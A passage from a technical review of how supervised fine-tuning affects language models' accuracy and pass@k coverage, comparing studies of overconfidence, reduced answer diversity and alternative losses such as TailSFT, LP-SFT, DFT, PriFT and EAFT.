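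None of the extra data helped with the four extremely hard problems. Sun and colleagues had chosen these because the models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, almost always failed them, so the low scores again partly reflect how the problems were selected. But the teacher also solved them in only 9.4% of attempts. It tended to force familiar methods onto them, such as setting up coordinates for a geometry problem, and its students mostly used the same strategies. Sun and colleagues had another language model compare the students' solutions to medium problems with R1's, and it rated about half of them almost identical and the rest mostly similar.

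## When longer fine-tuning makes correct answers harder to find

In the AIME experiment by Sun and colleagues, adding more training solutions eventually stopped raising the share of problems solved at least once. In other experiments, that share fell as SFT continued, even while accuracy on a single try was still rising.

### Better with one try, worse with thousands

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on another 500. They trained it to state the final answer immediately, without any written working. Pass@k changed as follows with each epoch:

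| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

In a 70-billion-parameter version of the model, coverage at 4,000 tries fell similarly, from 84.2% to 65.9%. The table shows that three more epochs reduced coverage, but it has no row for the base model, so we can't tell from it whether SFT as a whole did too.

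Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence. Cross-entropy training keeps raising the probability of each training answer towards 1. A model trained repeatedly on the same examples can come close to that, and it also becomes very confident on held-out questions, where its most probable answer is often wrong.

In the earlier graph example, one rule is right for 90% of graphs and the opposite rule is right for the other 10%. A model that picks the two rules 90% and 10% of the time is right on 82% of graphs with one try and 95.7% with eight. If further training makes it 99.9% sure of the common rule, its accuracy rises to 90% with one try but falls to 90% with eight. Its cross-entropy on new graphs also rises from 0.33 to 0.69, which shows that such extreme confidence comes from overfitting the training examples.

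To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues measured the probability the model gave its greedy answer on each test question. It rose throughout training, and by the end only a small portion of the answers given high probability were correct. They also proved an upper limit on the probability a model should give its top-ranked answer if it has $k$ tries, and the limit falls as $k$ grows. The proof assumes that answers the model ranks higher are at least as likely to be correct, which was roughly true of their models.

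Easy examples seem to do the most damage. Chen and colleagues calculated how a training step on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect pass@256 on the test set. Early in the first epoch, problems at every level would have raised it. Near the end of that epoch, the second-easiest problems would no longer have helped, and the easiest would have lowered it. The model was already more confident on easy problems, so further training on them probably did little except increase that confidence.

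### Solutions or guesses

A model that writes no working has little opportunity to solve a hard problem, so many of its successes in thousands of tries could be guesses. Chen and colleagues also tested the same model on AIME 2024, which makes this easy to check because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The second column below gives the score that random guessing among those 1,000 numbers would achieve:

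| Tries | Random guessing | After epoch 1 | After epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 23% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 80.5% | 35.8% |

After one epoch, the model was only slightly better than random guessing with up to 256 tries, and worse than random guessing with 4,000. Its score of 80.5% is therefore not evidence that it could solve the problems. The score fell to 35.8% mostly because the model had begun to guess from a narrower range of numbers.

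MATH answers take more varied forms, so random guessing would succeed less often there. But according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), 56% of the problems in a MATH set of 7,500 have answers of a type with a limited number of possible values. We have no good estimate of how many successes in the first table were guesses, but at 4,000 tries, most of them could easily have been.

The results with written reasoning support this interpretation. When Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on full solutions, pass@16 rose from 30.2% after one epoch to 40.9% after five, whereas with direct answers it had fallen. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% after three epochs and was 60.9% after five, a drop small enough to be sampling error. The model also became less overconfident than with direct answers. Chen and colleagues did not report results beyond 64 tries for training on full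 solutions, so pass@$k$ could still fall at larger $k$.

### A loss for many tries

Chen and colleagues propose training for the number of tries that the model will have. Their loss, called direct coverage optimisation, is

$$-\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the example answer. The expression in the outer brackets is the chance of producing that answer at least once in $N$ samples, and with $N = 1$ the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

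$$F = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}.$$

With $N = 256$, an answer with a probability of 0.001 receives 88% of the usual gradient. At 0.01 it receives 21%, and at 0.05 almost none. Training therefore mostly raises the probability of answers that 256 samples might miss.

After five epochs of training with written reasoning and $N = 64$, the new loss gave a higher pass@64 than cross-entropy (64.3% compared with 60.9%), as intended, but a lower pass@1 (7.8% compared with 9.9%). With direct answers, the best $N$ for training was always close to $k$, the number of tries in the test, so no single $N$ was best for every $k$.

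Chen and colleagues also tried the loss on formal theorem proving, where a proof assistant checks every step, so a model can't succeed by guessing the final answer. Limiting confidence helped much less there. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with cross-entropy had a success rate of 37.4% within 4,000 attempts on the MiniF2F test. The new loss raised this to 38.7% when applied to whole proofs and to 39.5% when applied to single steps at the best setting. On theorems from the Lean library Mathlib, the best single-step setting raised the rate from 55.6% to 56.5%.

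Five models trained with different limits on confidence together proved 62.2% of the Mathlib theorems, while the cross-entropy model proved 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. Each of the five evidently found some proofs that the others missed.

### Fewer different solutions

Coverage can also fall when models do write out their reasoning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased maths problems with solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

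They drew 100 solutions per GSM8K test problem from Gemma at different stages of training. They measured variety by counting distinct final answers, counting distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and comparing the meaning of the texts using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. Variety fell on all three measures as training went on. Since the sequences of operations also became more uniform, the model was settling on one way of solving each problem as well as one wording.

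Success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 or 1, which lowers pass@k even if the average stays the same. For two tries, the relationship is exact:

$$\text{pass@}2 = 1 - \left[(1-\bar p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)\right],$$

where $\bar p$ is the average success rate and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ its variance across problems. If every problem has a success rate of 0.5, pass@2 is 75%. If half the problems have a rate of 0.9 and half a rate of 0.1, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@2 is only 59%. For more tries, Dang and colleagues prove a similar upper bound, which also falls as the variance grows.

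One remedy is to average the model's parameters from after the first epoch with those from the end of training. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the final model. Raising the sampling temperature also made answers more varied, but it reduced accuracy and never reached the averaged model's pass@k. Further training with GRPO worked better from the averaged model than from the final model or an early one.

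Combining two existing models recovered the missing solutions without new data, which suggests that long SFT had not erased them. A comparison of sampling methods supports the same conclusion. With ordinary sampling, the best pass@4 for any Gemma checkpoint on GSM8K was 67%. Dang and colleagues estimate that taking the model's four most probable distinct answers would have given 83%. Many correct answers were therefore still among the model's most probable, but repeated sampling kept producing the same wrong answer.

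The decline also depends on the training data. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 long solutions generated by R1, improvement in pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 eventually slowed, but neither score fell. This fits the earlier finding that models distilled from R1 have higher pass@k than their base models.

### Sharpening when every answer is acceptable

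Questions with many equally good answers show what SFT does to probabilities when correctness plays no part. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word replies to 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named. In an earlier psychological study, only 31% of people who listed trees named oak first.

To find where in training this uniformity arises, Parikh tested public models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time. SFT raised this to 54%, partly by teaching the model to answer at all, and the remaining stages, which used DPO and reinforcement learning, raised it to 57%.

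Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities each model assigned to about six popular answers per category, which does not require the model to produce an answer. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of SFT was close to pure sharpening. The model ranked the most common answer first in 68% of the categories both before and after SFT, but that answer's share of the probability among the candidates rose from 44% to 58%.

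The prompt "pick a word" had a different result. The OLMo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 samples, which puts the word's probability below about 1.5%. After SFT, it was the most common choice, at 14%, although it appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. The prompt has no correct answer, but if "serendipity" were one, it would count as new. Even then, the base model may have missed it because it was not properly answering the prompt.

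In the one-word results, most of the change happens during SFT, but this may not hold for longer responses. According to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), the content of responses from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models keeps converging during preference optimisation, which comes after SFT.

### Keeping the base model's alternatives

The same narrowing happens at individual tokens within longer solutions. In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) took solutions that the base model had written to MATH problems. For each token in the text, they listed the alternatives to which the base model had given a probability of at least 0.05. SFT on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, lowered the probability of between 3.7% and 13.3% of these alternatives to below 0.001, depending on the model.

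Before SFT, such a token would appear on average at least once in 20 tries at that position, and afterwards less than once in 1,000. But an alternative token need not lead to a different solution. In one of the study's examples, the base model divides its probability equally between "of" and "by". In others, the alternatives are digits in a journal reference. The count therefore shows that SFT removes alternative tokens, but not how many correct solutions are lost with them.

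Wang and colleagues add a second term to the loss to preserve these options. At each position, they take the base model's ten most probable tokens, remove the one in the training example, and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. If $\hat q$ is the result for the base model and $\hat p$ is the result for the model in training, the loss at that position is

$$-\log p(y) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat q \,\|\, \hat p),$$

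where $y$ is the training token. If the base model gave three alternatives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, SFT can shrink them to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 at no extra cost, because their ratios stay the same. The second term only penalises changes in the ratios. In principle, all three could still fall below 0.001 together, but in practice only 0.8% to 1.8% of the plausible alternatives did.

These are the results for the base model Qwen3-14B after SFT on a mixture of maths, programming and general instructions:

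| Test | Base model | Standard SFT | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 69.5% | 51.6% | 64.2% |
| MATH-500, pass@16 | 89.4% | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| AIME 2021–2026, pass@1 | 7.0% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| AIME 2021–2026, pass@32 | 26.1% | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| MBPP+ (programming), pass@1 | 69.6% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| MBPP+ (programming), pass@10 | 87.9% | 81.5% | 85.7% |

Standard SFT made this model worse at everything in the table, and on MATH-500 it reduced pass@1 much more than pass@16. The direct-answer experiment showed the opposite pattern, so overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The training solutions may have been worse than the model's own. LP-SFT prevented most of the damage but hardly improved on the base model. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, standard SFT did better than LP-SFT on maths, with a pass@16 of 45.8% on MATH-500 compared with 42.0%. Wang and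 colleagues suggest that a stronger base model's alternatives are more worth preserving.

### Skipping examples that have improved most

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, keep the ordinary loss but leave some examples out of each update. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, calculate the base model's average loss per token on every example and store it.
2. At each training step, calculate the current loss on a small batch of examples and subtract the stored value.
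3. Drop a set fraction of the batch, choosing the examples whose loss has fallen most.
4. Update the model on the remaining examples with ordinary cross-entropy.

Suppose the loss on one example has fallen from 2.0 to 0.8, and the loss on another from 0.5 to 0.4. TailSFT drops the first example because its loss has fallen more, by 1.2 compared with 0.1, whereas a rule that dropped examples with a low loss would drop the second.

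The comparison is with the base model because the ideal distribution described earlier removes the base model's wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Rescaling multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so the loss on each should fall by the same amount, whatever its starting value. If the loss on one answer has fallen much further than on the others, that answer has some of the probability that the others should have.

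Malladi and colleagues prove that when this ideal is the target, a well-chosen limit on the fall gives coverage at least as good as standard SFT or any fixed limit on the loss. The proof covers a single question. Because its target contains only answers that the base model already gives, the result is about preserving correct answers during sharpening, not adding new ones.

The first test used graphs with exactly eight valid paths each. Pretraining taught a small transformer to choose among the eight at random. The SFT data then showed only one path per graph, chosen by one of two opposite rules, and it was very hard to tell from the graph which rule applied. A model that chooses at random finds that path 12.5% of the time with one try and 66% of the time with eight.

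Standard SFT ended with the lowest cross-entropy and the highest pass@1, but three methods that skip examples had substantially higher pass@8. One of them, TailSFT, subtracts each example's starting loss and did slightly worse than the other two, which ignore it. Every example in this task should start with the same loss, so subtracting it only adds noise.

The language-model experiments used the base model OLMo-3 7B, with one maths dataset, three programming datasets and several tests for each. TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than standard SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and test, while its pass@1 was higher in some combinations and lower in others. The largest gain was on CruxEval-O, where the model must predict a program's output. After training on one of the programming datasets, the model reached a pass@16 of 41.0% with TailSFT and 24.2% with standard SFT.

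Comparing both methods with the untrained model shows that coverage does not always fall during SFT:

| Test | Measure | Base model | Standard SFT | TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | pass@1 | 36.8% | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| | pass@16 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2022–2025 | pass@1 | 5.2% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| | pass@16 | 20.9% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| OMEGA-500 (maths) | pass@1 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
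| | pass@16 | 26.1% | 32.8% | 32.6% |

On MBPP+, standard SFT greatly improved accuracy while coverage stayed about the same, which is what sharpening would produce. Both measures fell on AIME and rose on OMEGA-500. These two results came from training on the same maths dataset, so the effect of SFT on coverage depends on the test as well as the training data.

Better coverage also helped later RLVR. Malladi and colleagues ran GRPO from both kinds of fine-tuned model in five matched comparisons, and the TailSFT version ended with a higher pass@1 every time, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. Coverage probably mattered because GRPO needs at least one correct sample to learn from a question, and they drew only four samples per question. With the dataset used for the MBPP+ figures above, TailSFT was 1.7 points behind standard SFT before GRPO and 3.9 points ahead afterwards.

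The TailSFT paper predicts where its method will help by comparing the base model with a standard SFT run. It converts each model's success rate on each problem into an expected pass@16, then divides the sum of the decreases caused by SFT by the sum of the increases. For example, suppose SFT lowers the success rate on one problem from 5% to 1% and raises it on another from 10% to 40%. Average accuracy rises from 7.5% to 20.5%, but expected pass@16 falls by 41 points on the first problem and rises by only 18.5 on the second, so the ratio is 2.2.

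The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 combinations. On the problems used to calculate the ratio, TailSFT improved pass@16 in ten of these 11 and made almost no difference in the eleventh. TailSFT also helped in several combinations with a ratio below 1, so a low ratio is not a reason to rule it out.

The ratio uses only problems on which the base model's pass@16 was between 5% and 95%. This excludes every problem the base model never solved, where new correct answers would appear. A ratio above 1 shows that SFT lost more than it gained on problems the base model could already sometimes solve, but not whether SFT enabled the model to solve others.

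A falling pass@k has a similar limitation, because it combines gains and losses. If the model learns to solve 5 new problems out of 100 during SFT but can no longer solve 15 others, pass@k falls by 10 points.

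## Changing the loss according to the model's confidence

Researchers can also test what kind of learning a task requires by replacing cross-entropy with a loss that gives almost no weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If fine-tuning only has to sharpen probabilities, the new loss should work at least as well as cross-entropy, because the tokens that matter already have a fair probability. It should fail if the task needs answers that the model almost never gives, because the tokens in those answers will hardly affect training.

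### Strong, intermediate and weak starting points

Li and colleagues made this comparison in *Beyond Log Likelihood* with a family of losses,

$$f^{\alpha}(p) = \frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the example token. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the loss $-p$ plus a constant. The push on the example token's logit is $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 10$, training therefore pushes hardest on tokens with a probability of about 0.91. They also tested a version of cross-entropy that ignores tokens with a probability below 0.2.

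To estimate how much a base model already brings to a task, they averaged the probability it gave to each token of the training examples. On this basis they chose maths as a strong task, medicine as an intermediate one and "figfont" puzzles as a weak one. In these puzzles, the model has to read text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. They trained each model for one epoch on 67,000 maths problems, 23,000 medical questions or 40,000 puzzles. The scores are average accuracy on five maths tests or ten medical tests, and the share of exact matches on 20,000 test puzzles:

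| Task | Base model | Mean token probability | Before SFT | Cross-entropy | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0% | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.76 | 2.5% | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 18.6% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
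| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 19.5% | 38.0% | 36.3% |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.01 | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.01 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

In maths, training with the loss $-p$ beat cross-entropy by 4 to 16 points. Cross-entropy did about as well as $-p$ when it excluded tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.2, so those tokens account for most of the difference.

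The puzzles are the clearest case of new correct answers in the table. Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the 20,000 test puzzles before fine-tuning and 35% afterwards, so it must have learned something general about reading the letters. But the other three models solved almost none with either loss, so the evidence that cross-entropy can teach this task comes from only one model.

Minimising the loss $-p$ means maximising the mean probability of the training tokens, yet on the puzzles cross-entropy reached a higher mean. Training with $-p$ probably concentrated on the few tokens that were already likely. It left all four models' answers less similar to the correct text than before training.

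### Where the ranking reverses

In medicine the two losses performed almost equally well. Cross-entropy scored 1.7 points higher for the model with a mean token probability of 0.50, 1.3 higher at 0.53 and 0.1 higher at 0.56, while $-p$ scored 0.3 higher at 0.59. The ranking therefore seems to reverse at a mean probability a little below 0.6, although Li and colleagues consider these differences within statistical variation.

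They also varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10. In maths, accuracy rose until $\alpha$ was about 1 and then stayed stable. On the puzzles, the best value was 0.1, and performance fell quickly as $\alpha$ approached 1.

In another test, Li and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on general instructions, and compared responses from the two losses on AlpacaEval2, which judges which of two responses is better. After an adjustment for length, the response from the $-p$ model won 41% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 50% with 7 billion and 58% with 14 billion, so $-p$ went from losing to winning at about 7 billion. They also lowered the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the smallest model to $10^{-6}$ for the largest, although they describe model size as the only thing that changed. The test also measures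 preference, which depends on more than correctness. In maths, the advantage of $-p$ grew steadily from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Two other tasks fit the pattern. On programming, which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B already handled well, $-p$ reached 77.8% and cross-entropy 74.7%. On exam questions in seven languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Nepali, cross-entropy raised two models from 7–8% to about 16%, while $-p$ raised them to 11.5% and 13.3%. These questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Both models started below that, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give a valid answer.

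### Training on only some of the tokens

Li and colleagues then ranked the tokens in the maths data by the probability the base model gave them, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on different parts of the ranking. Training on only the top 10% gave the best results, well above standard SFT on every token. This held for cross-entropy, for $-p$ and for a third loss that favours likely tokens even more. Training only on unlikely tokens sharply reduced performance, and most of the harm from using cross-entropy on the full data came from the bottom 10%.

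The base model gave more than 80% of these tokens a probability above 0.55, so it was probably already close to certain of the top 10%. Those tokens can hardly have contained anything new to it. Most of the improvement in maths from this dataset therefore looks like sharpening, which may include finishing solutions in the expected form more consistently.

A medical experiment had the opposite result. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 multiple-choice questions and split the tokens into a likelier half and a less likely half, using the base model's probabilities. Average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.4% before training and 33.4% after standard SFT. Training on the likelier half lowered it to 30.6%, while training on the less likely half raised it to 35.7%. The less likely tokens seem to have contained most of what the model needed to learn.

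### What token probabilities leave out

A model can give solutions a high mean token probability and still be unable to answer the questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave the maths solutions a mean of 0.80 but got fewer than 1% of the test questions right. Each token's probability is calculated with the solution's earlier tokens already supplied, and routine tokens dominate the mean. In the earlier example, a 100-token solution has one crucial token at 0.001 and the rest at 0.99. Its mean is 0.98, but the model would take the crucial step only about once in 1,000 tries.

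Unlikely tokens also include both useful and useless material. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single example solution combines essential reasoning with interchangeable wording, formatting, personal style and occasional errors. *InfoSFT* (2026) adds that a correct response can be rare even for an expert when many others are equally valid. But some unlikely tokens matter a great deal. In long solutions, *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that tokens marking key turns in the reasoning still had a high loss after SFT, averaging 1.5 for solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and 1.8 for those by gpt-oss-120b (typical probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.17).

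Wrong labels alone can reverse the ranking of the losses. Before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, Qwen2.5-7B already answered 81% of the questions correctly in OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. After fine-tuning on 5,000 more questions with correct labels, its accuracy was 91.0% with cross-entropy and 86.2% with $-p$. When they added some wrong labels, accuracy fell to 27.2% with cross-entropy, barely better than guessing, but only to 85.0% with $-p$. The size of the collapse is surprising because they describe the added noise as small. They class the clean version as a weak task and the noisy one as strong, although both use the same base model and questions and differ only in how reliable the labels are.

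The style of the solutions matters too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, fine-tuned four models on maths solutions of three average lengths: 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned, and the others were base models. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests, with cross-entropy first and $-p$ second:

| Model | Short solutions | Medium solutions | Long solutions |
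|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8% / 37.4% | 42.8% / 44.1% | 45.6% / 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3% / 43.0% | 47.5% / 48.4% | 56.1% / 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% / 33.9% | 39.2% / 39.6% | 46.4% / 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3% / 21.8% | 29.2% / 29.6% | 30.3% / 23.3% |

The models and the subject stayed the same, yet the ranking reversed for all four. Yu and colleagues suggest that the unlikely tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, whereas those in long solutions include words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which appear where the reasoning changes direction. After training with $-p$ on the long solutions, Qwen2.5-7B also had trouble ending its answers, which averaged about 29,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 after training with cross-entropy.

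The datasets differed in source as well as length, since the short solutions came from a public collection and the others from Qwen3-4B. Yu and colleagues also did not tune the training settings separately for each loss. Still, the reversal is too large and consistent to ignore. It also weakens the inference behind these experiments, because even when cross-entropy does better, and training therefore needed some tokens to which the model had given low probability, the model may have learned a way of working from those tokens rather than an answer it had never given.

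### Higher accuracy without more coverage

Pass@k gives a more direct answer than the ranking of losses. The PriFT study by Wang and colleagues included DFT, a method that multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the token's current probability and treats that weight as a constant. Its gradient is the same as that of $-p$. They trained two base models on 100,000 maths examples and drew 16 answers per test question:

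| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% | 29.9% | 66.4% |
| Standard SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 57.4% |
| PriFT, weights from the base model | 39.7% | 68.6% | 36.7% | 63.8% |

The single-try results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B closely match those of Li and colleagues, so the advantage of $-p$ on this kind of data is well established. But pass@16 after DFT was 9 to 10 points below the base model's. Much of the gain in accuracy was therefore sharpening, and the fine-tuned model lost some answers that the base model could reach.

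Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to a self-reinforcing loop. A token that starts out likely receives a large weight, which makes it more likely and so increases its weight further, while an unlikely token receives less and less weight. In their medical experiment, the most likely tokens moved towards a probability of 1 and the least likely towards 0. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) likewise found that DFT made Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more certain of its next token on AIME 2024 problems, while standard SFT made it slightly less certain.

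PriFT breaks the loop by taking the loss weights from the unchanged base model. This restored most or all of the lost pass@16, ending above the base model in one case and below it in the other. PriFT still gives unlikely tokens little weight, so it is better suited to preserving correct answers than to adding new ones.

Yu and colleagues also measured pass@16 after training on correct solutions of medium length. With Qwen3-4B-Base, $-p$ raised accuracy from 19.1% to 44.1% but barely changed pass@16 (62.8% before, 62.5% after), which is almost pure sharpening. Cross-entropy reached a similar accuracy, 42.8%, but raised pass@16 to 69.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, pass@16 was also higher after cross-entropy (68.1%) than after $-p$ (61.0%). With the other two models, the two losses gave pass@16 scores within about a point of each other. So at least for some models, training on the unlikely tokens in good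 solutions helps the model solve problems it would otherwise miss in 16 tries.

### Unsure, or confident in something else

The losses so far depend only on the probability of the example token. But a token can be unlikely either because the model is unsure what comes next or because it is confident in a different token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a "confident conflict" and distinguishes the two by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\ln k$ when $k$ tokens share it equally.

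Their method, EAFT, weights the cross-entropy of each token by the entropy $H_t$ of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by its maximum:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A calculation for four invented cases shows how the three losses differ. Assume that the example token is right, and treat the entropy weight as fixed during the update:

| Case | Example token | Other tokens | Push, cross-entropy | Push, $-p$ | Push, EAFT |
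|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | One at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Unsure, right answer among the candidates | 0.40 | Two at 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Unsure, right answer not among them | 0.001 | 19 sharing the rest | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.001 | One at 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Cross-entropy produces equally large updates in the last two cases, while $-p$ produces very small updates in both. Only EAFT distinguishes them, making larger updates where the model is uncertain and leaving its confident predictions mostly unchanged.

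Diao and colleagues tested EAFT on models that were already instruction-tuned. They measured accuracy on the trained task and the average on three general tests, which cover broad knowledge, following instructions and resolving pronouns in Chinese:

| Model and task | Task: before / SFT / EAFT | General: before / SFT / EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths | 68.3% / 69.4% / 69.3% | 81.1% / 76.5% / 80.1% |
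| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, maths | 43.8% / 66.5% / 65.5% | 84.8% / 81.6% / 83.7% |
| GLM4-9B, maths | 34.5% / 40.1% / 39.4% | 76.6% / 70.6% / 72.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6% / 73.6% / 73.7% | 86.1% / 81.3% / 84.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5% / 61.4% / 60.8% | 81.1% / 74.8% / 77.5% |

EAFT reduced forgetting in every row, by between a third and four fifths. The evidence that it learns the task as well as SFT is weaker, because SFT gained only about a point in three of the five rows. The 32-billion-parameter model is the best test, since SFT gained almost 23 points there and EAFT almost 22. DFT scored below standard SFT on maths with all three models. The largest scored 55.3% with DFT and 66.5% with SFT. The training solutions came from a much stronger model and had passed a check for correctness, so they probably contained less noise for DFT to filter out.

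Diao and colleagues looked at the conflicting tokens and found that many were names such as "Jayden", rare terms or noise. A model can solve a maths problem without learning to predict the name of the person in it, which may be why its performance drops so little when training ignores these tokens.

The researchers almost eliminated forgetting by skipping the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. When they instead skipped the 15% with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, maths accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 69.3% for EAFT. They conclude that conflicts carry information the model needs. But the second experiment also removed tokens on which the model was confident and right, so it can't show whether losing those tokens or losing the conflicts explains the lower accuracy.

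EAFT also does not improve everything that $-p$ improves. In the PriFT comparison, its maths accuracy was within half a point of standard SFT's for both base models, and its pass@16 was 7 to 10 points below the base models' own. One reason may be that EAFT puts very little weight on tokens the model already gives high probability, as the table of pushes shows, so it sharpens their probabilities even less than cross-entropy does.

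*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that adapts to how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The loss is meant to correct the model strongly on unfamiliar material and rely more on its existing predictions where it is confident.

### What SFT does in each case

When the model is confident and right, SFT changes little at each token and mostly adds confidence. This follows from the gradient, so it is the most certain of the four results. Whether the added confidence helps depends on the task. Training on the likeliest tokens improved maths accuracy a lot, but further confidence can also reduce coverage, as it did in the direct-answer experiments in the previous section.

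If the model is unsure but the right answer is among its candidates, SFT can make that answer dominant with a fairly small change. The evidence for this is also firm, because the experiments on MaybeKnown facts tested whole answers and not just tokens. This kind of uncertainty seems to be common within longer texts too. *LP-SFT* cites other recent work that found clusters of entropy values near $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$, which suggests that models often split their probability about evenly between two or three plausible tokens. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) accordingly gives tokens of moderate confidence more weight than those at either extreme.

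Some of this sharpening does not need the example token as a target. SCALE, a method developed by Li, He and colleagues, runs ordinary SFT and freezes the result. It then learns how strongly to apply each part of the SFT update, including whether to reverse it, solely to reduce the model's uncertainty. SCALE scored 1.9 to 6.1 points above DFT on maths with three models. Their analysis of a simple two-answer case shows that reducing uncertainty helps if the right answer is already the more likely one, but hurts if it is the less likely one.

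*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) notes that reweighting changes how strongly the model imitates the example but does not determine where the remaining probability goes. Reweighting alone therefore does not protect the plausible alternatives that SFT tends to remove.

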